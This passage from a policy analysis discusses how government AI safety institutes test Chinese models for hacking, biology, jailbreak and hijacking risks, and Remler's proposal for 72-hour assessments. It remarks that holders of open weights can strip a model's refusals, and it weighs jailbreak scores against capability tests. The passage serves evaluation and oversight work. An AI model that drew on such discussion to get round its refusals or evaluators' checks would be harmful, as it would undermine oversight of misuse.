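The record on cyberattacks fits this explanation well. AISI describes the jumps in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest it has seen. GLM-5.2 followed in June, with hacking skills close to those of an American model from February. In July, AISI and CAISI both published results on the hacking skills of Chinese models.

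Capability doesn't fully explain the timing, though. CAISI had included hacking exercises in its tests since September 2025, when DeepSeek's best model could solve only 40% of them. Capability explains the timing of the biology tests even less well. R1 had already outscored virologists on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but CAISI didn't publish biology results for any Chinese model until almost 18 months after R1's release. Even then, it tested only whether GLM-5.2 would answer, not whether its answers were right.

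Remler objects to judging Chinese models by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model could do it better. A growing American lead could therefore make officials complacent while the danger increases. Remler wants evaluators to define specific dangerous abilities and report when a Chinese model acquires them.

This is the better approach for judging misuse, and UK AISI and CAISI took it when they concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks. But the size of the lag still matters to defenders. A bank can use an estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind to judge roughly how long it has to fix the flaws that the best closed models can already find.

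### Downloadable weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, so a jailbreak score is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model. The score is more useful for assessing hosted services such as DeepSeek's app, where users can't alter the model and the company can add filters. The risk of someone misusing a downloaded model depends mostly on the model's capabilities. Remler adds that when attackers run a Chinese model on their own machines, American defenders can't monitor its output or cut off access, whereas a company with a closed model can do both.

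Z.ai's precautions with GLM-5.3 had the same limit. Identity checks gave Z.ai some control while it was the only company running the model. Two weeks later it published the weights, and anyone with enough hardware could run the model without an identity check.

If open weights had been evaluators' main concern, they would have put most of their effort into testing the capabilities of models with refusals removed. OpenAI ran such tests on its own open-weight model before release. CAISI has moved in this direction by testing hacking more thoroughly, but it left GLM-5.2's refusals in place. Concern about open weights does not easily explain why jailbreak tests of R1 were popular in 2025, but those tests were quick to run and their results were easy to put in a headline.

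The owner of a self-hosted agent wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to remove its defences, so open weights don't make hijacking tests less useful. The same is true of tests for political slant and insecure code.

### The proposal for assessments within 72 hours

Remler recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The rule would cover seven leading developers and apply to upgrades such as R1-0528 as well as new model families. Classified findings would go to other agencies and, where appropriate, to allies within 96 hours. Remler also asks Congress to give CAISI $10–20 million a year for evaluating Chinese models, calling its current budget modest and its work on China ad hoc.

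CAISI has become faster but is still far from this target. It published its results on R1 more than eight months after the model's release. It completed the GLM-5.2 assessment in 22 days and published the one on GLM-5.3 after 34 days. Only the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out within a week, and it covered hacking alone.

Remler argues for the deadline mainly because companies and researchers start using a new model immediately. Even a preliminary warning would help them more than a thorough report that arrives after they have built products on the model. Testing may also not be the main cause of delay, since Remler writes that the department held back its first three assessments for weeks or months after the technical work was finished.

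A short deadline would affect the choice of domains, however. Remler proposes running, at minimum, the hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship tests from CAISI's 2025 reports. These are the quickest to run, but they leave out the hacking and biology risks that much of *Red Lines* is about. Remler also wants the rapid assessments to cover capabilities, but three days would allow only automated tests.

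Haste also makes mistakes more likely. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first gave GLM-5.3 a score on ExploitBench that was far too low, and discovered the error only by reading the logs. Under a 72-hour deadline, an agency might have published that score and told the public that a dangerous model was harmless.

CAISI could reduce this risk by publishing quick results on hijacking and jailbreaks as provisional, then adding results on hacking and biology once its testers have checked that the model is running properly. Remler's plan also allows for slower work through a separate classified programme at the Energy Department's national laboratories to attack and test Chinese models. Businesses and foreign governments would see the programme's findings only if officials chose to release them.
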